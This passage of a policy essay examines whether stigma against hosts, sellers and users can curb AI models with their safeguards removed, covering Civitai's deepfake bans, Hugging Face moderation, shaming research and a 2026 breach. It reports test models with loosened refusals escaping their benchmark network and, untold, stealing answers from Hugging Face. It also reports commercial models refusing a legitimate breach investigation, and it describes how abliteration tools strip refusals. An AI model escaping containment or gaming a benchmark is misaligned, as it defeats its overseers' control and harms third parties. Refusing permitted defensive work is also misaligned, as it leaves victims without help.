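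The surveys can't show how many people have already held back because of disapproval. An admission rate of around 2 percent could mean that disapproval deters nearly everyone, or that it keeps people from admitting what they did to a researcher. Thorn's findings suggest that stigmatising unrestricted models would fail to deter many of the young people who make deepfakes, because they used ordinary-looking apps from an official store.

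## Pressure on hosts, developers and business users

Organisations look like better targets for stigma than private users. A boy who makes a sexual deepfake on his phone can keep it secret, but the companies that host the model, sell the app and process the payment have names, customers and investors, and most would lose something if the public connected them with the picture. However, when a company drops a disgraced product, someone less concerned about stigma can take it over.

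### Naming employers that break safety rules

The best evidence that bad publicity changes companies' behaviour comes from workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American safety law, inspects fewer than one percent of workplaces a year. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent these to local newspapers and trade magazines. The south-eastern office already did this. When it announced $73,275 in penalties against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, the local paper ran the story the same day.

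*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses the cutoff as a natural experiment, because an employer with $41,000 in penalties is much like one with $39,000 but was far more likely to be in the news. OSHA hadn't announced the rule, so employers had no reason to bargain their penalties down to just below the cutoff. Other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of a publicised employer later had 73 percent fewer violations, about 0.6 each instead of 2.3. Serious accidents also fell. News about a neighbour had more effect than an inspection, which earlier research had found cuts a workplace's own later violations by 28 to 48 percent.

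Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, because a release reaches many employers. In a talk also called *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2022), he said that similar workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. If there were 280 such workplaces, for example, one release would have the same effect as 210 inspections. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put the figure at 40 or more, so the exact number is uncertain, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

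Johnson compared places with strong and weak unions to test whether employers were only reacting to news that OSHA was handing out large fines. After a press release about a neighbour, employers improved a great deal where unions were strong but not at all where they were weak. He concluded that managers feared workers would respond to the information by, for example, quitting or demanding repairs. Union members may also be quicker to call an inspector, so the test doesn't completely rule out fear of fines.

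Customers sometimes acted too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring company a week after a press release about the manufacturer's safety violations. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson recalls a chief executive who told the head of OSHA that he didn't care about the fines but dreaded a press release. Johnson also says that OSHA's releases later fell from a few dozen a month to four or five.

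The union result fits Link and Phelan's requirement that stigmatisers have power. The same newspaper story changed employers' behaviour in one county and had no effect in another, depending on whether its readers could punish the employer. A website that hosts AI models has no workers at risk from them, and many of its users want the models to stay, so any pressure has to come from someone else the site depends on.

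### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai, a site where people share models that generate images, came under pressure from the companies that process its card payments. Many of the site's models are small add-ons called LoRAs, which teach a general image model one subject, such as an actress's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 of the site's models and other files and found that 33,804 imitated real people.

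In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site lost its card processor anyway and had to stop taking cards on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same week, it banned every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) explains that the ban was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". A similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing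 AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Miller predicted that banks would shun AGI companies in much the same way. 404 Media, which had repeatedly reported on pornography made with Civitai's models, says the processors didn't want to be associated with it. But Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, an American law on non-consensual intimate images that President Trump signed that week. The processors may have feared legal trouble as much as embarrassment, and the timing fits both explanations.

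Civitai later regained ordinary card payments through the processor Stripe. It credits its moderation system, which let its partners see how much control it had over what users posted. The site could therefore recover its standing by changing its conduct, which is how Braithwaite thinks shaming should end.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and gave the original uploaders a short time to retrieve their work. Users had expected the deletion and had begun organising an archive on Discord, a chat service, earlier in May. By July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

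Many of the copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress's name on Hugging Face would not find them. The archivists had built a website where anyone could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the new copy. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had kept a list of everything Civitai deleted, and the reporter found the copies by entering items from that list into the archivists' site.

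About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on one other site within two months. The true share was probably higher, because the archivists were still uploading and may have used other sites too. But a curious person who would have browsed Civitai now had to know about the archive to find the models, and casual users are the most likely to give up, as they did when police closed darknet markets. The news coverage may have helped some of them by telling them that the search site existed.

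Nobody seems to have counted how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban, so its effect on use is unknown. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had already counted 77,912 downloads a month of deepfake models on Hugging Face, and 98.6 percent of those downloads were of models of women.

In *Monet*, a much larger study covering the following year, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models that advertised a service at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. This broad definition includes ordinary pornography, which Civitai allows, and 9,065 models that copy characters from films, games and comics. Only 935 offered the likeness of a real person, compared with the 33,804 on Civitai alone before the ban. Openly advertised models of real people have probably become much rarer, but Wang and colleagues searched for incriminating words, so they would have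 missed any model labelled "Test model".

CivArchive lists models from other sites, with links to the files, and publishes no content rules. Wang and colleagues also found that a large number of Civitai models appeared there the day after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025. They call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers put their models. A bulk import by the archive itself seems more likely, because everything they found on CivArchive was a copy from elsewhere and thousands of developers are unlikely to have moved on the same day. The number of new Civitai models in the study hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, perhaps because most of them broke none of the site's rules.

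Wang and colleagues found 8,318 models on CivArchive, and Civitai had already removed 997 of them, or about 12 percent. This percentage doesn't show how often bans fail, because it is a share of the archived models they found rather than of the models Civitai banned. Measuring that would require starting from a list of banned models and looking for each one, as 404 Media did.

| Removal | What went | What remained available |
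|---|---|---|
| Civitai, real people, from May 2025 | At least 50,000 models | Over 5,000 on Hugging Face by July 2025 |
| Civitai, various rules, up to May 2026 | Unknown | 997 models through CivArchive |
| Hugging Face, July 2025 | Some of the models on a list from journalists | The others on the list, and more from the same uploaders |
| Hugging Face, October 2026 | One model sold as a hacking tool | Similar models, some by the same creator |

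### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still on its site more than a week after 404 Media's story, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company had seemed easy to shame because it presents itself as the ethical AI company, its executives had written in Teen Vogue that deepfake pornography must end, and its rules forbid sexual content made without consent. One of the models, which made sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager, had been on the site for almost five months, so it was there before Civitai's ban.

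Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had found. By July 24 the company had removed some of them, but it had not banned the few users who had uploaded most of the collection. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it. She didn't say whether the company looked for it on its own initiative.

Bad publicity thus got results one model at a time, in response to a list that someone else had drawn up. Like the sports organisers Buechel and colleagues describe, a host has a reason not to search its own files. If it waits for complaints, it only has to deal with the models that journalists find.

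Press coverage continued but did not settle the matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports a search of Civitai and Hugging Face at the end of 2025 for code words used in this trade. The search found more than 29,000 models, but the words included "realistic" and "girl", so many of those models may be harmless. A year after Transformer's report, Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, wrote that researchers had again found deepfake models on the site.

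Hugging Face has also been inconsistent about text models. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. "Abliterated" means that someone has removed the part of the model that makes it refuse. The creator's other altered models stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the creator's own tests. An altered model from a different account also stayed up, although its makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain the difference. Its rules forbid models designed for hacking, but a lack of safeguards alone doesn't prove that a model was designed for that.

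If hosts remove models because of their names, uploaders will change the names. Wang and colleagues found 66 image models with disguised words in their names, such as "Su1cide" and "CR1M3". The altered GLM-5.3 would be just as capable under a less provocative name.

Experts disagree about what Hugging Face should do. Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering models without safeguards on a mass scale is a different matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, calls them censorship. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to make the technique possible, said he felt "a bit torn". When the people a company respects disagree, it has no clear standard to meet to protect its reputation. But Hugging Face was also slow to act on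 deepfakes of real women, an issue on which almost everyone in its circle agrees, so disagreement can't fully explain its slowness.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face might change how Hugging Face weighs pressure to restrict unsafe models. Like the corporate owners in Miller's prediction, Nvidia has a bigger reputation to protect than Hugging Face does. It also sells the chips that people use to run these models.

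### A few sites and a few hundred accounts

A campaign against hosts has few targets. Civitai and CivArchive held 79 percent of the image models in Wang and colleagues' study. Downloads are even more concentrated. Multiplying each site's average downloads per model by its number of models gives a total of about 209 million. CivArchive's models account for 92 percent of these and Civitai's for 8 percent, while the other six sites, including Hugging Face, together have less than half a percent. The split between the top two is unreliable because CivArchive's figures probably include downloads from the sites where its models first appeared. The most popular model, which makes sexual images, has 19 million downloads, about a tenth of the total.

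Hugging Face matters beyond its own downloads because CivArchive uses it as its main store for archived files. Wang and colleagues traced CivArchive's Hugging Face links to 3,820 files, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. A third of the folders containing these files held more than 100 model files each, and two held the same 9,982 files. Four fifths of the folders had no description or a blank one, and only 12 percent carried Hugging Face's warning that the content isn't suitable for everyone.

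CivArchive has no published rules or takedown procedure, so moral appeals to its operators are unlikely to work. Hugging Face has rules and a reputation to protect, and it could cut many of CivArchive's links by closing a few hundred accounts. But only a quarter of the archived models had copies on Hugging Face, and the archive also draws on Civitai, SeaArt, TensorArt and several smaller sites. The archivists could also move the files again, though each move would take some effort and lose some users. The archive would be less useful if the sites with the most to lose stopped storing its files.

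Developers can also exploit a host's reputation for strict moderation. Four developers in the study had pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of their own models. If a strictly moderated site copied one of these models without permission, the phrases could trigger its censors and get the copy deleted.

### Businesses that sell unrestricted models

Some of the people who make these models earn money from them. The largest linked group that Wang and colleagues found, with 668 models, had a priced order form listing 649 characters and styles, and a document showing 914 finished commissions. Another developer's shop recorded more than 3,000 payments. These sellers rarely need to use their real names, so public disgrace has little effect on them, but they need someone to process their payments. The pressure that worked on Civitai could work on them too, at least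 until they switched to a less strict processor or to cryptocurrency.

Established businesses also supply the models. Runware, a company that runs image models for paying customers, offered 3,928 of the models in the study. Its customers need neither a powerful computer nor a copy of the file. Runware doesn't say how much people use these models, so outsiders can't tell whether dropping them would cost it much. A company like this has more to lose than an anonymous uploader if its other customers object. It can also end all use of a model on its own computers, whereas people can keep using copies they downloaded from Hugging Face.

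The start-up Abliteration AI is openly named after the practice that a stigma campaign would condemn. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reports that the company removes refusals from models, which helps security teams and creates new risks of misuse. Its customers presumably regard a model that doesn't refuse as a professional tool, and condemnation from people who would never buy one might even serve as advertising. Critics can easily identify a company that operates openly, but their criticism can't hurt its business if its buyers approve of what it sells.

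### When commentators can keep developers safe

Most AI developers, unlike Abliteration AI, sell to people who would prefer a safe product but can't tell which products are safe. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models this situation using evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy whoever is doing better than they are. Developers choose whether to pay for safety. Commentators, such as journalists and reviewers, choose whether to pay for an investigation or guess. Users either follow the commentators' advice or never adopt the product, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules.

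In the paper's main example, a developer gains 4 when people adopt its product, and making it safe costs 0.5. The table shows what the developer earns if all users follow the commentators and no regulator acts.

| | Commentators investigate | Commentators guess, and are wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 0 | 2 |

When commentators investigate products, nobody adopts an unsafe one, so developers make safe products even without a regulator. If commentators guess instead, a safe product is as likely to get a bad review as an unsafe one, and developers have no reason to bear the 0.5 cost of safety.

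That result depends on whether investigating pays. Commentators gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong, and they will investigate if

share of users who follow them × chance that a guess is wrong × (gain + loss) > cost of investigating

Suppose commentators gain 1 from a correct report and lose 1 from a wrong one, a guess is wrong half the time, and an investigation costs 0.5. If every user follows the commentators, the expected benefit of investigating is 1, so they investigate. If only 40 percent of users do, the benefit is 0.4, so they don't. If an investigation costs 5, the gain and loss must add up to more than 10 even when every user follows them. Below that, accurate reporting breaks down and unsafe products spread.

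Anything that makes unsafe models harder to find helps their developers. 404 Media could link the files on Hugging Face to real women because two academics had listed what Civitai deleted. Without that list, a reporter would have had to download and test thousands of files called "LORA".

Balabanova and colleagues found that when commentators do their job, regulators stop checking developers. If the press later lost interest or money, developers might go unwatched for some time. Newspapers have been closing, and Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter about research that found more corporate violations, of many kinds, in places that had lost their local paper. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. The simulated commentators investigated when the reputational reward was large enough, though this is better evidence of how chatbots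 respond to a list of payoffs than of how journalists behave.

The paper's model fits unrestricted AI systems badly, whatever the cost of investigating. In the model, users want safety because an unsafe product gives them only a fifth of the benefit of a safe one in the main example, or even harms them. But someone who wants an AI system to write ransomware gets the full benefit, while other people suffer the harm. An accurate report that a system refuses nothing would put off a hospital but attract a criminal. Commentators can discipline a company whose chatbot gives its own customers dangerous advice, but their warnings about a system with its safeguards removed may help some readers find it.

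Even ordinary users may stop paying attention. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, models users who deal with a developer many times and can pay to check its conduct. Trusting a developer means checking less often. For example, take the same gain of 4 and safety cost of 0.5, with ten dealings between a user and a developer. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 4 each time and a safe one earns 3.5. If users always check and leave after the first bad experience, the unsafe developer earns 4 only once, an average of 0.4 per dealing, while the safe one still averages 3.5.

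But checking takes effort, and once most developers are safe, users who don't check do better than those who do. As users stop checking, unsafe developers can return. Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely used AI lasts only if the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. In July 2025, journalists did a similar kind of checking on Hugging Face, which removed some of what they found but let the uploaders keep their accounts.

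## Legitimate uses and the fairness of stigma

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, broke into Hugging Face. The company investigated with an open-weight model because the commercial models it tried first refused to help. Many security professionals concluded from the case that they need models that a broad stigma campaign would condemn, so it tests the first of the five conditions, agreement on what is wrong.

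### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it began with a malicious dataset on the site. When the company's computers processed the dataset, they ran the attackers' code. The agents used this access to collect passwords and other credentials, then moved into several internal systems over a weekend. The log of their actions contained more than 17,000 events, including some decoys. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

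According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the security team gave the log to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models to work out what the agents had really done. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

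On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the breach of Hugging Face. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can turn security flaws into working attacks. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters it uses in public. The models found an unknown flaw in software on the test network and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's answers and, without being told to attack another company, took them from its database.

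### Why a good use weakens a general stigma

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the episode to argue that American safeguards were making the country less competitive. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. SANS, which trains security staff, now recommends keeping a local open-weight model ready for investigations.

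Delangue's business depends on open models, so he would probably have praised them anyway. His company's written account was more careful, adding that the case is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. But when a training body recommends a tool, its students can own it without embarrassment, which makes it harder to stigmatise other owners.

Suppose that 1,000 programmers run a capable open-weight model on their own machines and 200 of them use it to break into other people's systems. A client who learns that a programmer has the model may reasonably worry, since one in five owners is a criminal. If 3,000 security staff then install the same model to prepare for an attack, only one owner in 20 is a criminal, and the client has less reason to worry even if nobody has become more tolerant of hacking. The 200 criminals are as dangerous as before, and they now have a respectable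 explanation if someone finds the model.

Better access to commercial models might reverse some of this. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, Hugging Face was neither an approved cyber defender nor an operator of critical infrastructure when it was attacked, so it could not get the restricted cyber models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme in which its models refuse fewer requests from trusted defenders. ORF Middle East objects that this does not help the next victim, whom nobody can identify in advance. A company under attack may also not want to send its stolen passwords to an outside developer, however helpful the developer's model is.

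### GLM-5.2 still had its safeguards

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, not a version altered to stop it refusing. The case shows that defenders can need an open-weight model, but not that they need an unrestricted one. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, nevertheless repeated his view afterwards that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for cyberdefence, according to The Stack. The attack came from closed models whose developer had deliberately reduced their refusals.

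In principle, a campaign could approve of GLM-5.2 and condemn only copies with the safeguards removed. Many altered models are easy to recognise because their names include "abliterated" or "uncensored". A company could also compare a file on an employee's computer with the developer's original, though an ordinary compressed copy wouldn't match either. Nobody makes that comparison at home, and a visitor who sees a Chinese open-weight model on a laptop can't tell which version it is.

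A model with safeguards can also be turned into one without them quickly. Heretic, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool for removing safeguards, needs two lines of instructions and sometimes only a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, the successor to Hugging Face's model, in September 2026. The model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, and in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. Someone who wanted to avoid the stigma could therefore keep a model with its safeguards and remove them when needed.

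I still expect the narrower stigma to do better than the general one, because a security team that follows SANS's advice can support it without condemning itself. But it would not accommodate security testers who want a model that never refuses, and they would have to explain themselves.

### Is a refusal censorship?

Weidmann defends unrestricted models by arguing that a model only supplies information. He told Stokel-Walker that removing a model's safeguards turns it into an "answering machine", and he told NPR that criminals will use any generally useful tool. On this view, the person who acts on an answer is to blame. Legitimate users of these models include police officers simulating a terrorist attack and researchers studying malicious software. Ordinary chatbots also refuse some harmless requests, which is annoying for a novelist and caused much more serious problems for Hugging Face's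 investigators.

The comparison with a search engine is weaker than it looks, because many responses in the Tech Against Terrorism trial went beyond what a web search would return, and a search engine can't adapt malicious code to a particular victim's computer. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worries even more about models encouraging their users. Some altered models respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

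Weidmann also argues that a few large companies decide what their models will discuss, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. The July case supports him to some extent. OpenAI's staff could run a model with few refusals against a hacking benchmark, while Hugging Face could not get a commercial model to read its own logs. But this is mainly an argument for letting many people have capable models, and the ordinary GLM-5.2 met Hugging Face's need.

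Critics worry about how many people can now attack others. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said that AI nearly as capable as the best was available to anyone, whatever their intentions. On one cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. In a chat room that supports Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Kurtz sells protection against hackers, and the other two examples are anecdotes, but they show that people with bad intentions know about the tools.

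Skilled criminals could manage without ready-made altered models, so most of the extra harm would come from people who have the intention but not the skill. If one person in 1,000 would attack a hospital given the means, a group of 1,000 experts able to remove a model's safeguards would include one attacker, while a million people able to download an altered copy would include 1,000. Alan Woodward objects to mass distribution for this reason. Heretic weakens his objection because it lets people remove safeguards with almost no skill. If anyone can alter a model in minutes, the decisive step is publishing the original weights, which a stigma on altered copies would not affect.

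In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman argues for restricting access before that step. OpenAI, which he co-founded, at first released its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, so that companies could find and repair their flaws before attackers did. The delay helps only the defenders OpenAI trusts, and only until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. Brockman acknowledges that several companies have since released open-weight models with cyber capabilities.

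Andrew Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he was torn. He has better grounds for an opinion than most people, since he and his colleagues discovered in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals controls whether it refuses requests. His hesitation seems reasonable to me, because nobody can count how many attacks altered models have enabled or how many they have helped prevent.

### Who decides what is sanctioned

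A campaign against unsanctioned models would avoid this argument by leaving the decision to an authority. But authorities change their minds, and some have a stake in the decision. The American government's controls on Fable 5, which lasted about three weeks from June 2026, followed reports that users could get around the model's safeguards on hacking. If stigma had followed the government's decisions, people would have had to start disapproving of Fable users in June and stop in July.

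The government wanted safeguards that attackers couldn't get past, but in July Anthropic's safeguards stopped people who were defending themselves. Stricter filters usually block defenders more often. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, noted that the United States was then considering a ban on open-weight AI. If a ban had already covered GLM-5.2, Hugging Face's investigators would have been using an unsanctioned model, but probably few people would have despised them for it.

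In China, someone who removes a model's refusal to discuss political prisoners breaks the government's AI rules, but many people abroad would admire that person. If all unsanctioned use were stigmatized, those admirers would be expected to join the Chinese government in condemning the act.

Employers usually have better reasons for their rules, such as keeping clients' files confidential. But a rule meant to stop staff from sending files to an outside chatbot may also forbid a model that runs entirely inside the company, as GLM-5.2 did at Hugging Face. The blind software professionals who secretly used banned AI at work were breaking a legitimate employer's rule, yet few colleagues who knew their reasons would have thought worse of them.

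Deciding which outsiders count as trusted defenders is most awkward when a competitor makes the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and Hugging Face distributes open-weight models that compete with theirs. Nothing suggests that either company treated Hugging Face badly because it was a rival. But a company that sells closed models gains customers when open ones get a bad reputation, so its warnings about them will persuade fewer people, even when they are true. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has the opposite interest, and listeners can discount his reassurances for the same reason.

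People don't need an authority to tell them that a sexual deepfake of a classmate or an attack on a hospital is wrong. Stigma requires agreement, which is much easier to find about these uses than about any type of model or any list of approved models.

### When public health uses stigma

Agreement would make stigma more effective, but it wouldn't make it fair. The fullest debate on its fairness is in public health, where officials had to decide whether to shame smokers. During the AIDS epidemic, most experts came to think that stigma spreads disease, because people who fear disgrace avoid tests and treatment. Many also thought it violates the dignity of people who are already disadvantaged.

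Bayer (2008), in *Stigma and the ethics of public health*, asked whether this was always true, given the apparent success of the campaigns against smoking. His case depends on three premises: the behaviour kills people, stigma reduces it, and a society can use a mild form of stigma without the cruelty of the worst forms. He accepts that the burden may be "inequitable in the near term", but if the policy works, some of the benefit goes to the people who bear the burden. Some smokers agree, including one of the Australians McFadden and colleagues interviewed, who called the stigma from tobacco control a "necessary evil".

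A novelist might run an altered model at home to write murder scenes. A smoker who quits out of shame will probably live longer, but the novelist gains nothing by giving up the model. The people who benefit are strangers whom some other user might have harmed. Preventing harm to others is normally a better reason to interfere with someone than protecting them from themselves, but the novelist isn't causing the harm. Bayer's argument also depends on stigma working, and the earlier sections give little reason to think it would change what people do in private at home. His premises better fit someone who uploads ready-made hacking models under a known name, whose conduct is visible and puts many other people at risk.

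Burris (2008), in *Stigma, ethics and policy*, replied to Bayer in the same issue of the journal. Drawing on Goffman's account, he denied that stigma is a matter of degree. He regards it as a cruel way of controlling people that is itself uncontrollable, even when the behaviour is very harmful. If he is right, a government can't impose a small amount of stigma the way it can impose a small fine.

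Link and Phelan's definition supports Bayer's view that stigma comes in degrees, since people can lose more or less status. Burris's argument that campaigners cannot control stigma is more convincing. California's campaign mostly attacked smoking and the tobacco companies, yet some employers ended up refusing to hire smokers. If the novelist's use of an "uncensored" model became public, the first people to hear about it might only tease her. Others would assume that she wanted it for pornography or bomb recipes, and no campaign organiser could stop them.

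### Shame, disgust and anger

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to punishments that shame people, such as making an offender hold a sign in public. In Reason's interview *Discussing Disgust*, she said that an interest in shaming people is inconsistent with respect for citizens' equal dignity. She does accept some other emotions in law. She thinks anger is a proper basis for it because anger involves a thought about harm, and she also accepts fear for our safety.

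Nussbaum's distinction applies clearly to AI. Anger at someone who used a model to shut down a hospital is a response to harm. Fear of what a model could do can justify rules about publishing it. The novelist has harmed nobody, so anger doesn't apply to her, and a campaign that made people find her creepy would depend on disgust. However, Nussbaum's argument concerns the state. It counts against a government campaign to humiliate users, but not against a friend thinking less of one.

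Deigh (2006), in *The Politics of Disgust and Shame*, thinks Nussbaum's arguments work best against Patrick Devlin's political programme, which would have let ordinary people's disgust help decide which customary morals the criminal law should enforce. On that reading, her criticism might not apply to a campaign to stop cyberattacks, but it would apply to one that opposes altered models because people use them to write violent or erotic stories.

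The philosopher Thom Brooks replies in *Shame on You, Shame on Me?* that courts already share Nussbaum's worry about dignity and allow shaming only within safeguards. This is a fair defence of court-ordered shaming, where a judge can limit how long an offender holds a sign, but it doesn't apply to informal stigma, which no judge limits.

*Stigmatization and Denormalization as Public Health Policies*, an essay based on Kant's ethics, argues that officials who want to create stigma will be tempted to manipulate the public with fear and disgust instead of giving reasons, and that people who look down on a group become complacent about their own conduct. Someone who despises users of altered models may feel safe with an ordinary chatbot, although models with their safeguards in place also gave dangerous help in the Tech Against Terrorism trial.

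### Mistakes and the lack of appeal

10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications built on unrestricted models as explicitly malicious. If individual users divided in the same way, which is probably too pessimistic, an employer who rejected everyone known to use such a model would be wrong about three people in four. It would be a scandal if three-quarters of the people a court convicted were innocent, but informal stigma can be that inaccurate without anyone noticing, because nobody keeps a record of the judgments.

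Stigma tends to fall on the wrong people, because criminals hide their altered models while a novelist may mention hers in an interview. In one experiment, British participants who could destroy strangers' bonuses punished workers who admitted heavy AI use far more than those who denied using it. Because people disapprove of the model however it is used, the novelist could lose as much work as someone who wrote ransomware with it.

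In *The stigmatization dilemma in public health policy*, Ploug, Holm and Gjerris conclude that deliberate stigma is almost always illegitimate, partly because officials can't estimate its benefits and harms well enough to know whether it is proportionate. They also say it is justified only if no less stigmatising method would achieve the same result. One possible alternative for AI is to filter material about biological weapons out of a model's training data, which stigmatises nobody. Early research described by NPR found that this can reduce the model's dangerous answers on the subject.

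Ploug and his co-authors allow for cases in which every option stigmatises someone. In 2012 two Danish journalists asked which pig farms had tested positive for an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. The authorities refused, partly to protect the farmers from stigma, but secrecy can leave other people under suspicion. Similarly, if hosts of AI models never identify the accounts that distribute hacking models, people may suspect everyone who uses a Chinese or open-weight model. Ploug and his co-authors advise choosing the option that stigmatises the fewest people, as briefly and mildly as possible, and never permanently. For a host, this would probably mean naming the account and the model it removed, and withdrawing the notice if it had made a mistake.

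García López and Royo Bordonada propose in *Medidas de salud pública y estigma* that affected groups should take part in decisions about measures that may stigmatise them, with independent ethical oversight and compensation for people harmed. A health ministry could do all of this, but an online crowd could not, and a novelist who lost a contract because of a rumour would have nobody to appeal to. The closest thing to an appeal is what Braithwaite calls reintegrative shaming, in which people accept the offender back, but the novelist may not think she has anything to apologise for.

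### When condemnation becomes a badge

Smokers who call the stigma a necessary evil accept that smoking is harmful, but people who regard refusals as censorship don't accept that altered models are. Some of them advertise the lack of restrictions that critics condemn. Stokel-Walker found models on Hugging Face with "unrestricted" and "Abliterated-Cybersecurity-Unleashed" in their names. Weidmann named his tool Heretic, after people whom the Church condemned for their beliefs. He told NPR that he is already working to keep it available if the large platforms remove altered models.

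Such people would see an official campaign as proof that powerful institutions want to control what others may ask. It might also attract new users who had never heard of these models or who distrust the institutions involved. A campaign against one proven harm, such as a ransomware attack that closed a hospital, gives such people less to be proud of, because Weidmann's defense of the tool does not extend to criminals who use it.

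Pride in a name like "unleashed" depends on an audience that shares it. An anonymous uploader gains admirers by giving a model that name, but a hospital security manager who needs the same model would have to put the name on a list of approved software and explain it to the board.

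## What law adds to disapproval

Laws can strengthen disapproval of altered AI models by making it easier to object to them, as a hospital's list of approved software does. A nurse who sees an altered model on a colleague's computer can point out that it isn't on the list, without having to argue about whether it is dangerous. But current AI laws mostly bind a few large developers, so disapproval of people who run altered models at home would have to work without much legal help. Some norms have lasted for decades without such help, and others broke down once somebody had enough to gain from breaking them.

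### Changing behaviour without punishing anyone

Richard McAdams, an American law professor, gives the example of a one-way sign, which drivers obey even when no police are around because other drivers have seen it too and may be coming towards them. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* reports a lecture in which he argued that people also learn from laws what others believe. When a legislature bans smoking in bars, smokers learn that more people object than they had realised, and non-smokers learn that lawmakers think smoke is harmful. Non-smokers become more willing to complain, and smokers expect this and put out their cigarettes before anyone does.

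This works if both sides want to avoid an argument. McAdams concedes that some people enjoy one, and that the state needs penalties or legitimacy to influence them. People who defend altered models as a protest against censorship might well welcome an argument. A ban would still inform the many more people who have never heard of these models.

A law can also change what an act expresses, as Sunstein (1996) discusses in *On the Expressive Function of Law*. Suppose a security tester refuses to use an altered model on a client's network. If no law covers the matter, colleagues may think the tester timid. If a law forbids using the model, the refusal looks like ordinary prudence, and a tester who goes ahead reveals a willingness to break the law, which may worry clients more than the model does. Sunstein adds that lawmakers shouldn't pass a law to make a statement if the law would have bad consequences,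 however noble the statement seems. A symbolic ban could have had such consequences if it had kept Hugging Face's investigators from using GLM-5.2 during the July break-in.

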